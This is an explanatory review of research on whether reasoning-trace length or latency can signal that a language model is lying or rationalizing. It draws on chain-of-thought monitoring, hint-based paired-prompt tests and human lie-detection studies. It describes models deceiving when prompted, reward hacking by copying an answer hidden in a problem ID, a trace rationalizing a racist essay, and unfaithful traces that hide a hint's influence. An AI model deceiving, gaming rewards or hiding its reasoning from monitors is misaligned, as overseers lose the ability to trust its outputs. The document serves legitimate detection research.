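# Can reasoning effort or trace length reveal when a language model is rationalizing?

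## What would it mean for reasoning effort to reveal a rationalization?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives its final answer. In this reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, the model restates the problem, tries an approach, checks it and sometimes abandons it. Writing a trace helps models with hard problems, and it also lets researchers measure how much the model wrote, how long it took, and at what point in the trace the answer stopped changing. The question is whether any of these measurements can show that a model is deceiving someone, or that it is rationalizing, which means giving reasons for an answer when something those reasons omit had already determined it.

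One way to detect rationalization is to read the model's reasoning trace. Developers do this with a chain-of-thought monitor, a second model that reads the trace and judges whether something is wrong. The monitor must be able to access and understand the trace, and the trace must reflect what actually produced the answer. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, warn that traces may stop meeting those conditions. They look for a cruder signal, the length of the trace, which can be measured without reading it.

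### What an outsider can see

Language models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. The tokens in the trace are called reasoning tokens, and their number is the trace length. Latency is the time between sending a prompt and receiving the answer. It rises with trace length because every token takes time to generate, but it also depends on factors unrelated to reasoning, so the token count is a cleaner measure. Morales and colleagues shuffled the order of their test conditions partly to guard against unstable networks and busy hardware.

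Trace length is also often available when the trace itself is not. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its interface returns no raw reasoning text but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands depending on the problem. Google returns summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning, along with a count of all the thinking tokens. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for Claude, offers either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. The customer still pays for the full hidden reasoning, in a total that includes the visible reply, and can estimate the reasoning's length by subtracting the reply's length from that total. Anthropic's page also shows why latency misleads, since the reply starts to arrive sooner if the customer chooses the empty field, even though the model has done the same amount of thinking.

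Reasoning effort here means how much computation an answer needed, as it does in research on deception and shortcuts. Trace length is one imperfect measure of it. Companies that let customers turn a model's "effort" up or down use the word differently, to mean how much work the model should put in.

### Mistakes, lies, motives and omissions

A false answer may simply be a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mistakes from lies by comparing the truth, what the model believes and what it states. Because it is disputed whether models believe anything in the human sense, the paper treats as a model's belief the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. One of the paper's propositions concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. If a model answers 15% to a neutral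 question and then writes 15% in a press statement, it has made an honest mistake. If it answers 11.4% to the neutral question but writes "under 5%" in the press statement because the prompt asked for something flattering to the government, it is being deceptive.

Ren and colleagues avoid obvious role-play because it may not trigger genuine deceit, while Morales and colleagues tell the model to play a liar. To cover both, we need a fairly broad definition of deception as conveying something false, despite having information to the contrary, in a way that serves the speaker's goal or instructions.

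Motivated reasoning is different because the reasoner need not state anything it has grounds to think false. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, borrow the term from psychology for reasoning that works towards a particular outcome by playing up the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. They trained a small model to comply with harmful requests, then gave it principles that conflicted with doing so. In one trace, the model justified writing a racist essay as good for society because it would anger people, which would raise awareness and so help to combat racism. Howe and Carroll point out that such a trace can be a perfectly faithful record of the model's reasoning, even though that reasoning is bad and directed towards a particular conclusion.

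Faithfulness is a separate matter. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms the model actually used.

The clearest examples come from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), in which researchers examined a Claude model's internal computation. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, they could see it represent the intermediate step, the square root of 64, as its trace described. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. That trace is unfaithful but not motivated, since nothing was steering the model towards a particular number. (Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they could have missed the calculation.) When the prompt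 included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. This trace is both motivated and unfaithful, which is what most people mean when they say a model is rationalizing.

It is debatable how common that last pattern is. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that most unfaithful traces are neither deceptive nor purely after-the-fact. On this account, sentences appear in a trace because they help the model, by computing something or recalling a fact. Repeating a hint usually doesn't help, so the model leaves it out. The hint still influences many small choices. For example, it might raise the chance of a sentence favouring the hinted option from 5% to 10%. In support, the post describes an experiment on thirty problems in which the model continued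 from longer and longer openings of hinted traces, with the hint removed from the prompt. The longer the opening, the more often the model generally ended at the hinted answer. If this account is right, many unfaithful traces contain no early decision that a measure of effort could detect.

### The paired-prompt test

Nobody can tell these cases apart from the answer alone, so researchers need another source of labels. One approach is to alter the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that cut traces short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes. The more common approach is to use a pair of prompts, a design that goes back at least to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023.

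In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then compare the two answers. A hint is material in the prompt that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours it, a ready-made earlier reply that gives it, or a tag in the prompt's markup that labels it as correct.

Suppose a model is asked "Which planet has the longest day?" and given the options Mercury (A), Venus (B), Earth (C) and Jupiter (D). Two answers are defensible because "day" is ambiguous. Mercury has the longest time from one sunrise to the next, about 176 Earth days, while Venus takes the longest to rotate once, about 243. The prompt also includes a hint that an expert chose B.

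| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint towards B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated: the answer switches to the hint |
| B | B | Aligned: the answer would have matched anyway |
| A | A | Resistant: the model ignores the hint |
| A | C | No label: a switch to some other option, which is uncommon |

A resistant answer is easy to spot, because it differs from the hint. The cases in the first two rows are harder to tell apart. Suppose two models receive the hinted prompt, and each writes that Venus needs 243 Earth days to turn once, more than any other planet, and answers B. The fact is right, the inference is reasonable, and neither trace mentions an expert. But without the hint, one model had picked Mercury and the other had picked Venus, and the reader of the trace never sees those earlier runs.

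Mirtaheri and Belkin describe a case where Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, answered A to a science question, then switched to B when a markup tag pointed to it, and defended B without mentioning the tag. A monitor that read the whole trace judged that the tag had not motivated the answer, but a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, detected the tag's influence.

The labels are useful, but "motivated" here means only that the answer changed, whereas Howe and Carroll use the word for a way of reasoning. A motivated answer can be correct if the hint was right. It isn't necessarily a fault either, because deferring to an expert is often sensible, and the trace is unfaithful only if it doesn't mention the expert. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore drop traces that contain the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata" before they train their probes, except where the hint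 was given as an earlier reply.

Any extra text, not just a hint, might also change an answer. The model picked its most probable token at every step, which removes most of the randomness from the comparison. Answers also rarely switched to a third option, which suggests the changes weren't random, since random changes should produce many such switches. The hint's effect still depended on its form and the type of question. The ready-made reply changed the most answers and the markup tag the fewest, and models resisted hints more often on algebra problems than on common-sense questions.

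Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports unfaithful traces without them. One sign is that a model produces arguments for the same answer to two questions that cannot both have that answer.

### Comparing two groups of traces

A researcher with labeled traces can test whether the motivated or deceptive ones differ in length from the rest. Two numbers appear often in the results.

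The effect size d is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a group. If honest traces average 400 tokens and deceptive ones 500, and the standard deviation in each group is 200, then d = (500 − 400) / 200 = 0.5.

The AUC of a detector is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here that means picking one deceptive and one honest trace at random and asking how often the deceptive one is longer. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the two numbers are tied together:

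AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d of 0.5 then gives an AUC of about 0.64, and it takes a d of about 1.8 to reach 0.9. Real trace lengths do not follow a bell curve, because a few run very long. Morales and colleagues took logarithms of their counts for that reason, and the formula is at best a rough guide.

### Should effort rise or fall?

The argument that lying should increase reasoning effort comes from psychology. As Morales and colleagues summarize the research on people, a liar has to retrieve the truth, as an honest speaker does, but also suppress it and monitor both their own behaviour and whether the listener believes them. Lying may also require more deliberation. If reasoning tokens are a model's counterpart to human response time, lies should come with longer traces. However, some of these demands apply to models better than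 others. A model that picks a letter in a multiple-choice test has no facial expression to control and no listener to watch, so the remaining work is mostly finding the true answer and then choosing a different one.

Morales and colleagues added a useful control, a model told to answer without regard for truth. They predicted that it would write the least because it doesn't have to work out what is true, that a truthful model would write more, and that a lying model would write the most.

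The argument that reasoning effort falls when a model rationalizes starts from reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, reason that a model exploits a flaw when that is easier than solving the problem. In one of their set-ups, the prompt contains the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number, so a model that has learned to copy it has little to calculate.

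Wang and colleagues stress that a long, plausible trace can hide a shortcut, so their prediction is about how much effort the answer needed, not how long the trace is. They test it by early answering, in which they cut the trace at various points, make the model answer from what it has so far, and plot the reward it earns against the share of the trace used. If a copied answer is available after a tenth of the trace and earns full reward from then on, the area under that curve is 0.9. If the answer only becomes available after nine tenths, the area is 0.1. They call this area an AUC, but it describes a single response, unlike the AUC that measures how well a detector ranks cases.

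Both predictions could be right, but about different acts. A liar has to know the truth, whereas a model can copy an answer without ever working out the truth. A token count alone is not enough to tell which of these happened, and a copied answer with an elaborate defence could be as long as a lie.

*Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more likely to be honest, and more so the longer they reason, perhaps because deceptive answers are less stable and further deliberation tends to dislodge them. This is compatible with the idea that lying takes extra work. Deliberation might make lies rarer even if each remaining lie takes more tokens than the truth would have. If honest and deceptive answers were sorted together by length, the first effect would link length to honesty and the second would link it to lying, so the two could cancel out.

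## Do people take longer when they lie or talk themselves into something?

The idea that a lying model should write more comes from experiments on people, but the results of those experiments seem to conflict. Psychologists found almost no delay before liars answered in interviews, but a large delay when liars answered at a keyboard. Most of the conflict is due to how the researchers measured time and what they compared the lies with.

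### Why a lie should cost time

A liar has to make something up, keep it consistent with what they have already said and what the listener knows, suppress the truth, and watch the listener, as Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017) point out in *Lying Takes Time*. Psychologists call the mental effort a task demands its cognitive load. According to cognitive load theory, lying usually demands more of this effort than telling the truth.

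Jeffrey Walczyk and colleagues proposed a more detailed version, which divides lying into four stages: the truth comes to mind, the person decides whether and how to change it, they construct the lie, and they deliver it. Each stage can add time, but the theory also predicts that a simple or well-rehearsed lie might take no longer than the truth, because it needs little construction. Steven McCornack and colleagues argue that lying can even be faster than telling the truth when the truth is hard to recall and the lie comes to mind easily.

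Decent evidence suggests that when people lie, the truthful answer comes to mind first. Suchotzki and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose a truthful or deceptive answer by moving a Nintendo Wii remote towards it. When they lied, their arms initially strayed towards the truthful answer, and they took longer to reach the deceptive one.

It is less clear that liars actively suppress the truth. *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception* tested this by comparing the response-time gap between lies and truths across fast and slow responses. The gap normally widens as responses get slower, but if suppression takes a moment to take effect, the gap should stop widening among the slowest responses. This happened only among participants who were good at suppressing responses, as judged by how little lying slowed them. Suchotzki and colleagues call the research on this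 point inconclusive.

A delay might come from emotional arousal rather than extra thinking. People are slower to name the ink colour of emotional words, and lying may be more emotional than telling the truth, even about trivial things. Suchotzki and colleagues accept that arousal could account for part of the delay.

### Timing liars in interviews

A 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues found essentially no difference between liars and truth tellers in response time, the pause between the end of a question and the start of the answer (d = 0.02). The meta-analysis pooled 116 studies covering 158 possible signs of lying. Of the 50 signs examined in at least six studies, only 14 differed reliably between liars and truth tellers, and the strongest had an effect size of d = 0.55.

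*Paraverbal indicators of deception* (Sporer and Schwandt, 2006), a meta-analysis of how people speak when they lie, found that liars took slightly longer to respond. According to *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (Spence, Villar and Arciuli, 2012), the meta-analysis covered 41 studies and the effect on response time was d = 0.18. By the bell-curve formula given earlier, that is an AUC of about 0.55, so guessing that the slower of two answers was the lie would be right about 55% of the time. The effect varied widely between studies. It disappeared when liars had time to prepare, and it was larger when each participant told both lies and truths, which let researchers compare people with themselves. Spence and colleagues used that design with 19 Italian speakers, gave them no time to prepare, and found that they took longer to start stating a false opinion than a true one.

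People pause longer before answering when they lie, but Sporer and Schwandt found that deceptive messages were shorter on average than truthful ones. Someone who timed the whole reply instead of just the pause could therefore easily conclude that lying takes less time.

People are poor at spotting lies, which is unsurprising when the signs are this weak. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled the judgments of 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive, so an honest person under suspicion may seem more deceptive too.

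Lies are hard to detect because liars and truth tellers behave very much alike. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found more evidence for this explanation than for the alternative that people look for the wrong signs, such as a failure to make eye contact.

Even so, liars can take noticeably longer to start speaking without listeners detecting the lie. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015), 75 adults sat in circles of five and took turns giving true or false opinions on topics such as animal testing, with £50 prizes for the best liars and the best judges. Speakers took an average of 4.1 seconds to begin a true opinion and 5.5 seconds to begin a false one, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations and far larger than any in the two meta-analyses. False opinions were also shorter, at about 17 seconds against 22. The other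 four people in the circle judged correctly only 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

This experiment had three controls that most interviews lack. Each speaker gave both a true and a false opinion on each of the eight topics, learned only at the last moment which one to give, and was told to start talking as soon as they were ready.

### Timing liars at a keyboard

Suchotzki and colleagues argue that the older studies measured time badly, because researchers often used stopwatches, asked few questions, and did not ask people to answer quickly. Their own meta-analysis included only experiments in which a computer recorded the response time, participants could respond at once, and each participant gave both truthful and deceptive answers, with at least 20 trials of each. They discuss two older meta-analyses of interviews, including DePaulo's, and none of the studies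 in either met these conditions. The experiments they included numbered 114, with 3,307 participants who had taken one of four kinds of test.

| Test | What the participant does | Average extra time for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed Information Test | Denies recognizing every item on a list, including a few they do know, such as details of a staged theft | 49 milliseconds |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | Sorts statements with two keys. In one block, true events share a key with other true statements; in another, they share a key with false ones | 149 milliseconds |
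| Sheffield Lie Test | Answers the same questions truthfully or falsely, depending on a cue such as the colour of the text | 180 milliseconds |
| Differentiation of Deception | Lies about one set of items and tells the truth about a different set | 106 milliseconds |

Overall, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The pooled effect size was d = 1.26, which is large for psychology. No experiment in the final set found that lies were significantly faster.

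Some of that effect is probably publication bias, the tendency for journals to print striking results and leave weak ones unpublished. Small experiments give more scattered results than large ones, but without this bias the scatter should be even on both sides of the average. Here it was lopsided, as if small experiments with weak effects were missing. Suchotzki and colleagues used a standard correction that adds a mirror image for each unmatched experiment until the two sides balance. It added 23 hypothetical experiments and lowered the effect to d = 1.05. The correction is rough, because results can be lopsided for other reasons when experiments differ as much as these did. Better support for the corrected figure comes from experiments that mainly studied brain activity and measured response time secondarily. They gave d = 1.06, and their chance of publication didn't depend much on response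 times.

#### A large effect for whom?

Suchotzki and colleagues calculated that d by comparing how long each person took to lie and to tell the truth, then dividing the average difference by the spread of those differences. This mostly removes the large variation in people's general speed, because a slow person is slow at both, so d doesn't mean quite what it did in the previous section.

An experiment by Van Bockstaele, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015), in *When deception becomes easy*, shows how much this matters. In a control group of 40 students, lies took 1,520 milliseconds on average and truths 1,426. The individual differences between lies and truths had a standard deviation of 125 milliseconds, so

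d within people = 95 / 125 = 0.76

(The averages differ by 94 as printed and by 95 before rounding.) The students' own average speeds had a standard deviation of about 240 milliseconds, so for anyone who does not know how fast a given student usually is,

d between people = 95 / 240 ≈ 0.40

If students' average response times for lies and for truths both follow bell curves, about 78% of students are slower on average when they lie. But if you compare one student's average for lies with another's for truths, the lies are slower only about 61% of the time. Each average covers dozens of trials, so a single response time would be even less informative.

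The same conversion reduces the pooled effect from a d of 1.05 within people to about 0.5 between them, or an AUC of 0.64. This uses a correlation of 0.88 between people's lying and truthful response times, which Suchotzki and colleagues mostly assumed where experiments had not reported one. The effect is real, and the tests can work well on one person over many questions, but it gives little reason to treat a stranger's slow answer as a sign of lying.

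### Choosing what to compare a lie with

To attribute a delay to lying, a researcher needs a control question that the person answers truthfully and that resembles the critical question in every other respect. Police lie tests often lack such a question. After George Zimmerman shot Trayvon Martin in 2012, police compared the stress in Zimmerman's voice when he answered "Did you confront the guy you shot?" with the stress when he answered questions such as "Have you ever driven over the posted speed limit?" An innocent person may well react more strongly to the first question because it obviously matters more.

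The Concealed Information Test deals with this better. If the thief took a CD, the list might include several other things worth stealing. An innocent person would find them all equally plausible and should take equally long to deny each one. Only someone who recognizes the CD has a reason to hesitate over it. *Memory-Based Deception Detection* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment with a staged crime in which the test identified 89% of the guilty participants.

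A bad comparison can reverse the result. Suchotzki and colleagues excluded one experiment because its effect (d = −6.9) was far from the rest and in the wrong direction, with truths much slower than lies. Only one answer in ten was "yes", and all of those were truthful, so every lie was a "no". Participants presumably got used to pressing "no" and slowed down when they had to press "yes". The researchers were right to exclude the experiment, but the consistency of their results partly reflects what they counted as a fair test.

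Another criticism of laboratory research is that participants lie because they are told to. Geven and colleagues gave students a trivia quiz with a reward for a perfect score, and included two questions that almost nobody could answer without looking them up. They told some students to cheat and gave others only the opportunity. When the students later took a Concealed Information Test, both the 107 who had cheated on instruction and the 142 who had chosen to cheat were slower to deny the answers they had looked up. This is encouraging, but even the students who chose to cheat were instructed to conceal what they knew during the test.

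#### When liars are faster

*Jumping the gun* (Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger, 2017) found the reverse. Forty students each packed a bag, put on a virtual-reality headset and stood before an armed guard at an airport security checkpoint. Half had packed forbidden items, including a hammer and flammable liquid, and had to lie about them. The guard asked 16 yes-or-no questions. Eight were about dangerous or forbidden things, such as "Are you carrying any sharp objects?", and eight were ones everyone could answer truthfully, such as "Are you currently a student?".

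The liars took 0.84 seconds to answer when they lied and 0.95 seconds when they told the truth (d = 0.61). The two sets of questions differed, but the students with innocent bags took 0.93 seconds on both, so the questions probably do not explain the gap.

The experiment was small, and the evidence is weaker than those figures make it look. When Mapala and colleagues compared liars and truth tellers on the same questions about forbidden items, the difference was not statistically significant. Still, the result fits cognitive load theory if you take the exceptions seriously. A smuggler knows what the guard will ask and what the "right" answer is, so he doesn't have to construct one. That would explain why the liars were no slower. Mapala and colleagues suggest that they were faster because liars may hurry, deliberately or not, to seem confident.

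Response time is harder to use outside the laboratory because serious liars often know the question in advance, which shrinks the delay and may even make lies faster than truthful answers. But Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack (2005), in *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity*, found that people judging whether sentences were true were slower when they lied, whether or not they were prepared to deceive. Preparation seems to help more in an interview, where liars can work out a story beforehand, than in a task where they only have to press the wrong key.

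### Practice, motivation and countermeasures

Lying can also get easier with repetition. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues had one group lie on three quarters of the trials in a Sheffield Lie Test and another group lie on a quarter. The extra time people usually take to lie almost disappeared among the frequent liars and grew among those who rarely lied.

Van Bockstaele and colleagues suspected that the apparent effect of practice on lying speed was partly an artefact of task switching. Switching between any two tasks slows people down, and someone who mostly lies has to switch whenever an honest answer comes up. They repeated the experiment with 121 students and arranged the critical trials so that everyone switched between lying and telling the truth equally often. Frequent liars still made fewer mistakes when they lied than people who rarely lied. But lying now slowed all the groups, by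 88 milliseconds in the frequent liars and 57 in the mostly honest people, and the groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence that practice makes lying faster looks weaker.

The effect of motivation depends on the setting. In interviews, Sporer and Schwandt found a larger difference in response time between lies and truths when liars wanted to do well. At a keyboard, lying slowed people less in experiments that urged them to lie convincingly or beat the test. Suchotzki and colleagues suggest that motivated people may concentrate harder and so lie faster, or may disguise their lies by slowing down when they tell the truth. Checking whether lies get faster or truths get slower could distinguish these explanations.

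People can disguise their lies very well by deliberately changing how fast they answer. Suchotzki and colleagues separately pooled 17 experiments, with fewer than 400 participants in all, in which researchers explained how the test worked or how to beat it. Some participants learned to delay their truthful answers, and others to press their toes against the floor during truthful trials. The difference in response time between lies and truths fell from more than d = 1 to d = 0.13, too small to distinguish from no effect. Results varied widely, and nine of the experiments used the autobiographical test, which is probably the easiest to fool because all the deceptive trials come in one block and participants can change their speed for the whole block. But every test of this kind has the same basic weakness, which is that a liar can hide the delay by slowing down their truthful answers.

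### Can interviewers make lying harder?

If lying takes mental effort, an interviewer might expose liars by making the interview more demanding. *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017) examined techniques based on this idea. Interviewers can add mental load directly, for instance by asking people to tell their story backwards. They can encourage people to say more, on the theory that a truth teller has more to add. Or they can ask questions that a liar hasn't prepared for. Vrij and colleagues concluded from their own meta-analysis that these techniques help observers tell lies from truths.

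Timothy Levine and others disputed this in the same journal, arguing that the studies and the way Vrij and colleagues had combined them did not support the conclusion. Vrij and colleagues defended their analysis. The dispute is mostly about whether observers judge more accurately, and it is hard for an outsider to settle because the techniques differ so much. An unexpected question might help catch a liar who hasn't prepared an answer, even if cognitive load had nothing to do with it.

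The evidence goes against the narrower claim that mental load widens the gap in response time between lies and truths. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018) pooled experiments in which participants lied or told the truth under extra load. The gap shrank slightly (g = −0.18, where g is a close relative of d) because load slowed truthful answers. This makes sense in hindsight, since a truthful answer is quick when it comes to mind easily, and a distracted person loses that advantage.

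So lying may take more effort than telling the truth even if the advice to interviewers is wrong, because a harder task could hide the difference.

### Reasoning towards a welcome conclusion

Motivated reasoning need not involve suppressing a known truth or deceiving a listener, so cognitive load theory gives little basis for predicting how long it should take. Psychologists have instead studied how long people spend on evidence they hope is wrong.

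In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez gave students a fake medical test. Students put saliva on a strip of paper they believed would reveal an enzyme deficiency. The paper never changed colour. Some students were told that a change meant they were healthy and others that it meant they had the deficiency, so the unchanged strip was bad news for the first group and good news for the second. Students who got the bad news took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought the test was less accurate and gave more reasons why it might have gone wrong, such as unusual recent habits.

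The design is clever because everyone looked at the same strip of paper. But some of the extra time was probably spent watching the strip and hoping, not reasoning. Double-checking bad news also isn't always biased, since a person who feels well has some reason to doubt a bad test result.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found something similar in politics. In experiments published in 2006, they had students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more time on arguments that went against their own views, and when asked for their thoughts on them, mostly raised objections. They tended to accept arguments for their own side with little criticism, and rated those arguments as stronger.

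In both cases, people spent the extra time resisting an unwelcome conclusion, and they scrutinized a welcome one less. Bias makes people distribute their effort unevenly, so someone who talks themselves into something may be slow overall if they have a lot of contrary evidence to explain away, or quick if the first convenient argument is enough. To see the bias in a single case, you would need to know how long the same person would have spent on equally good evidence for the other side.

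#### Does more thinking mean more bias?

Psychologists also disagree about what people do with the extra thought. Dan Kahan argues that reflective people are better at defending what their political group believes. In a 2013 study, he gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems whose obvious answers are wrong, and told some of them that people on one side of the climate debate tend to score higher. Participants thought more highly of the test when they were told their own side did better, and this bias was strongest among those who had scored highest.

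In a later experiment by Kahan and colleagues, participants who were good with numbers read a small table about a skin cream more accurately than others did. But they were more divided along party lines than the others when the same numbers were about a ban on carrying handguns, apparently because they used their skill mainly when the obvious reading went against their politics.

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reached a nearly opposite conclusion in their 2019 paper *Lazy, not biased*. They showed people true and false news headlines. Those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling them apart, even when the headlines suited their politics. If reflection mainly served partisanship, these people should have been more likely to believe false headlines that favored their side.

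High scorers differ from low scorers in many ways besides how long they think, so neither side's evidence isolates the effect of thinking time. Bence Bago, Rand and Pennycook tested this more directly in 2020. They had participants judge each headline quickly while distracted by another task, then let them reconsider without time pressure. With time to think, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones.

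These results are probably compatible. Many false headlines are absurd, and readers who stop to think already know enough to reject them. A table of numbers about gun control is harder to interpret, and most people can check their answer only against their prior view. Deliberation seems to help when people have good information, but otherwise it may mostly give them better arguments for what they wanted to believe. We can't tell which is happening from how long someone deliberates.

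### Honesty under time pressure

The response-time experiments all measure how long it takes to tell a lie. Other studies test whether people are more likely to lie when they have no time to think. Even if lies take longer to tell, hurried people aren't necessarily more honest.

By contrast, a 2012 study by Shaul Shalvi and colleagues found more lying when people had to answer quickly. Participants rolled a die that only they could see and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people in the group lied, though not which ones. Participants under time pressure reported higher numbers, which the researchers took to mean that people are automatically drawn to the lie and need time to resist it.

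The finding hasn't held up well. In 2020 Ine Van der Cruyssen and colleagues published two direct replications of one of the original experiments and found no effect of time pressure. Valerio Capraro had reported that time pressure made people more honest in a game where one player sends another a true or false message. Nils Köbis and colleagues, including Shalvi, Verschuere and Rand, tried to explain the conflicting results in a 2019 meta-analysis. They found that pushing people to rely on intuition made them more dishonest when no particular person stood to lose, but not when there was an identifiable victim.

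Suchotzki and colleagues, writing before most of these results, suggest that the two kinds of research concern different stages of a lie. A large and easy reward may speed up the decision to lie, but the lie still takes effort to construct and deliver. If so, a hurried group could tell more lies even though each lie takes longer than a truth would have, and the same may be true of the models in *Think Before You Lie*. Suchotzki and colleagues point out that testing this explanation requires more experiments in which people choose for themselves whether to lie and researchers time both the choice and the answer.

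## What does the length of a model's reasoning measure?

Reasoning traces vary in length for many reasons unrelated to lying or rationalizing. The main one is that some problems are harder for the model than others. Models also tend to write more before giving a wrong answer, and some prompts, settings and models produce long traces regardless. Anyone treating a long trace as a sign of deception has to rule out these explanations first.

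### Harder problems, longer traces

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of tokens in models' traces with the time people took on the same problems. According to MIT News, the problems that need the most processing from reasoning models are also the ones people need time for.

Trace length can match human response time more closely across kinds of task than among problems of the same kind. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations for one model, DeepSeek-R1, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across seven kinds of task, average trace length and average human response time had a correlation of 0.97. This figure rests on only seven pairs of averages and mainly shows that some kinds of problem take both people and the model longer.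 Among problems of the same kind, the average correlation was 0.57. The square of that is about 0.32, so human response times account for roughly a third of the variation in trace length within a typical task.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, doubt that the model needs those extra tokens. On six of the tasks, they made gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write longer traces, shorter traces or no trace at all. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when it added one-digit numbers as when it added two-digit numbers, though people were slower with two digits. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and then reproduce the pattern.

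*Performative Thinking?* shows how this could happen, using much simpler models. Researchers trained the models from scratch on the written steps of a maze-solving algorithm, so the researchers knew exactly how many steps each maze required. The models often wrote very long traces for trivially easy mazes with open space. On unfamiliar mazes, trace length only loosely matched the true number of steps.

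Hu and Wang returned to arithmetic with more problems and finer comparisons, such as sums with and without carrying, or sums of two numbers and sums of three. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's open model at three effort settings, for a total of 48 comparisons. In 47 of them, the models produced more tokens on average for the harder problems. The larger model wrote significantly more when a sum in numerals involved carrying, and people also take significantly longer over such sums. When the sums were written in words, carrying had only a weak effect on both the model and people. If the model is only reproducing a pattern from its training, that pattern is detailed enough to include this difference between numerals and words.

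Both sides are probably partly right. Trace length follows difficulty, even in fine detail, but a model that writes 500 tokens on a problem may have needed only 50 to solve it.

### Models keep going when people give up

People and models can agree about which problems take longest and still spend the time differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues released, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. (This is a different Wang from those behind *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.)

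The main test used 400 visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. Some people evidently gave up early, while models that couldn't find the rule kept writing. Failed traces also contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful traces of the same length.

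Giving up explains only some of people's failed attempts, since many people worked hard and still failed. The median number of edits to the puzzle grid was 16 in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

The evidence about models is weaker than the evidence about people because each model tried each puzzle only once. Wang could compare models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't, but couldn't compare one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. The pattern also varied by task. Results on a set of intuitive questions about everyday situations were in the same direction, but on a test of relational reasoning, when Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups. The relational reasoning result for models is weak evidence because each model made only five to eight errors on that test.

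This complicates any analogy with human response times. A person who gives a quick wrong answer may have stopped trying, but models rarely seem to fail that way.

### Longer traces contain more errors

*ShorterBetter* (2025) includes the repeated attempts that Wang lacked. Two small reasoning models answered each of 150 mathematics problems ten times, and the analysis kept the problems that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Traces for wrong answers were longer than those for right answers by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Problem difficulty can't explain this difference, since the right and wrong answers were to the same problems.

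*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in three larger models on four benchmarks. The median incorrect trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. But the lengths of the two groups overlapped heavily, so length detected wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.68 to 0.70.

There are exceptions. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that most models did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 on the longest quarter. The correlations were small, though, and statistically significant in only two models.

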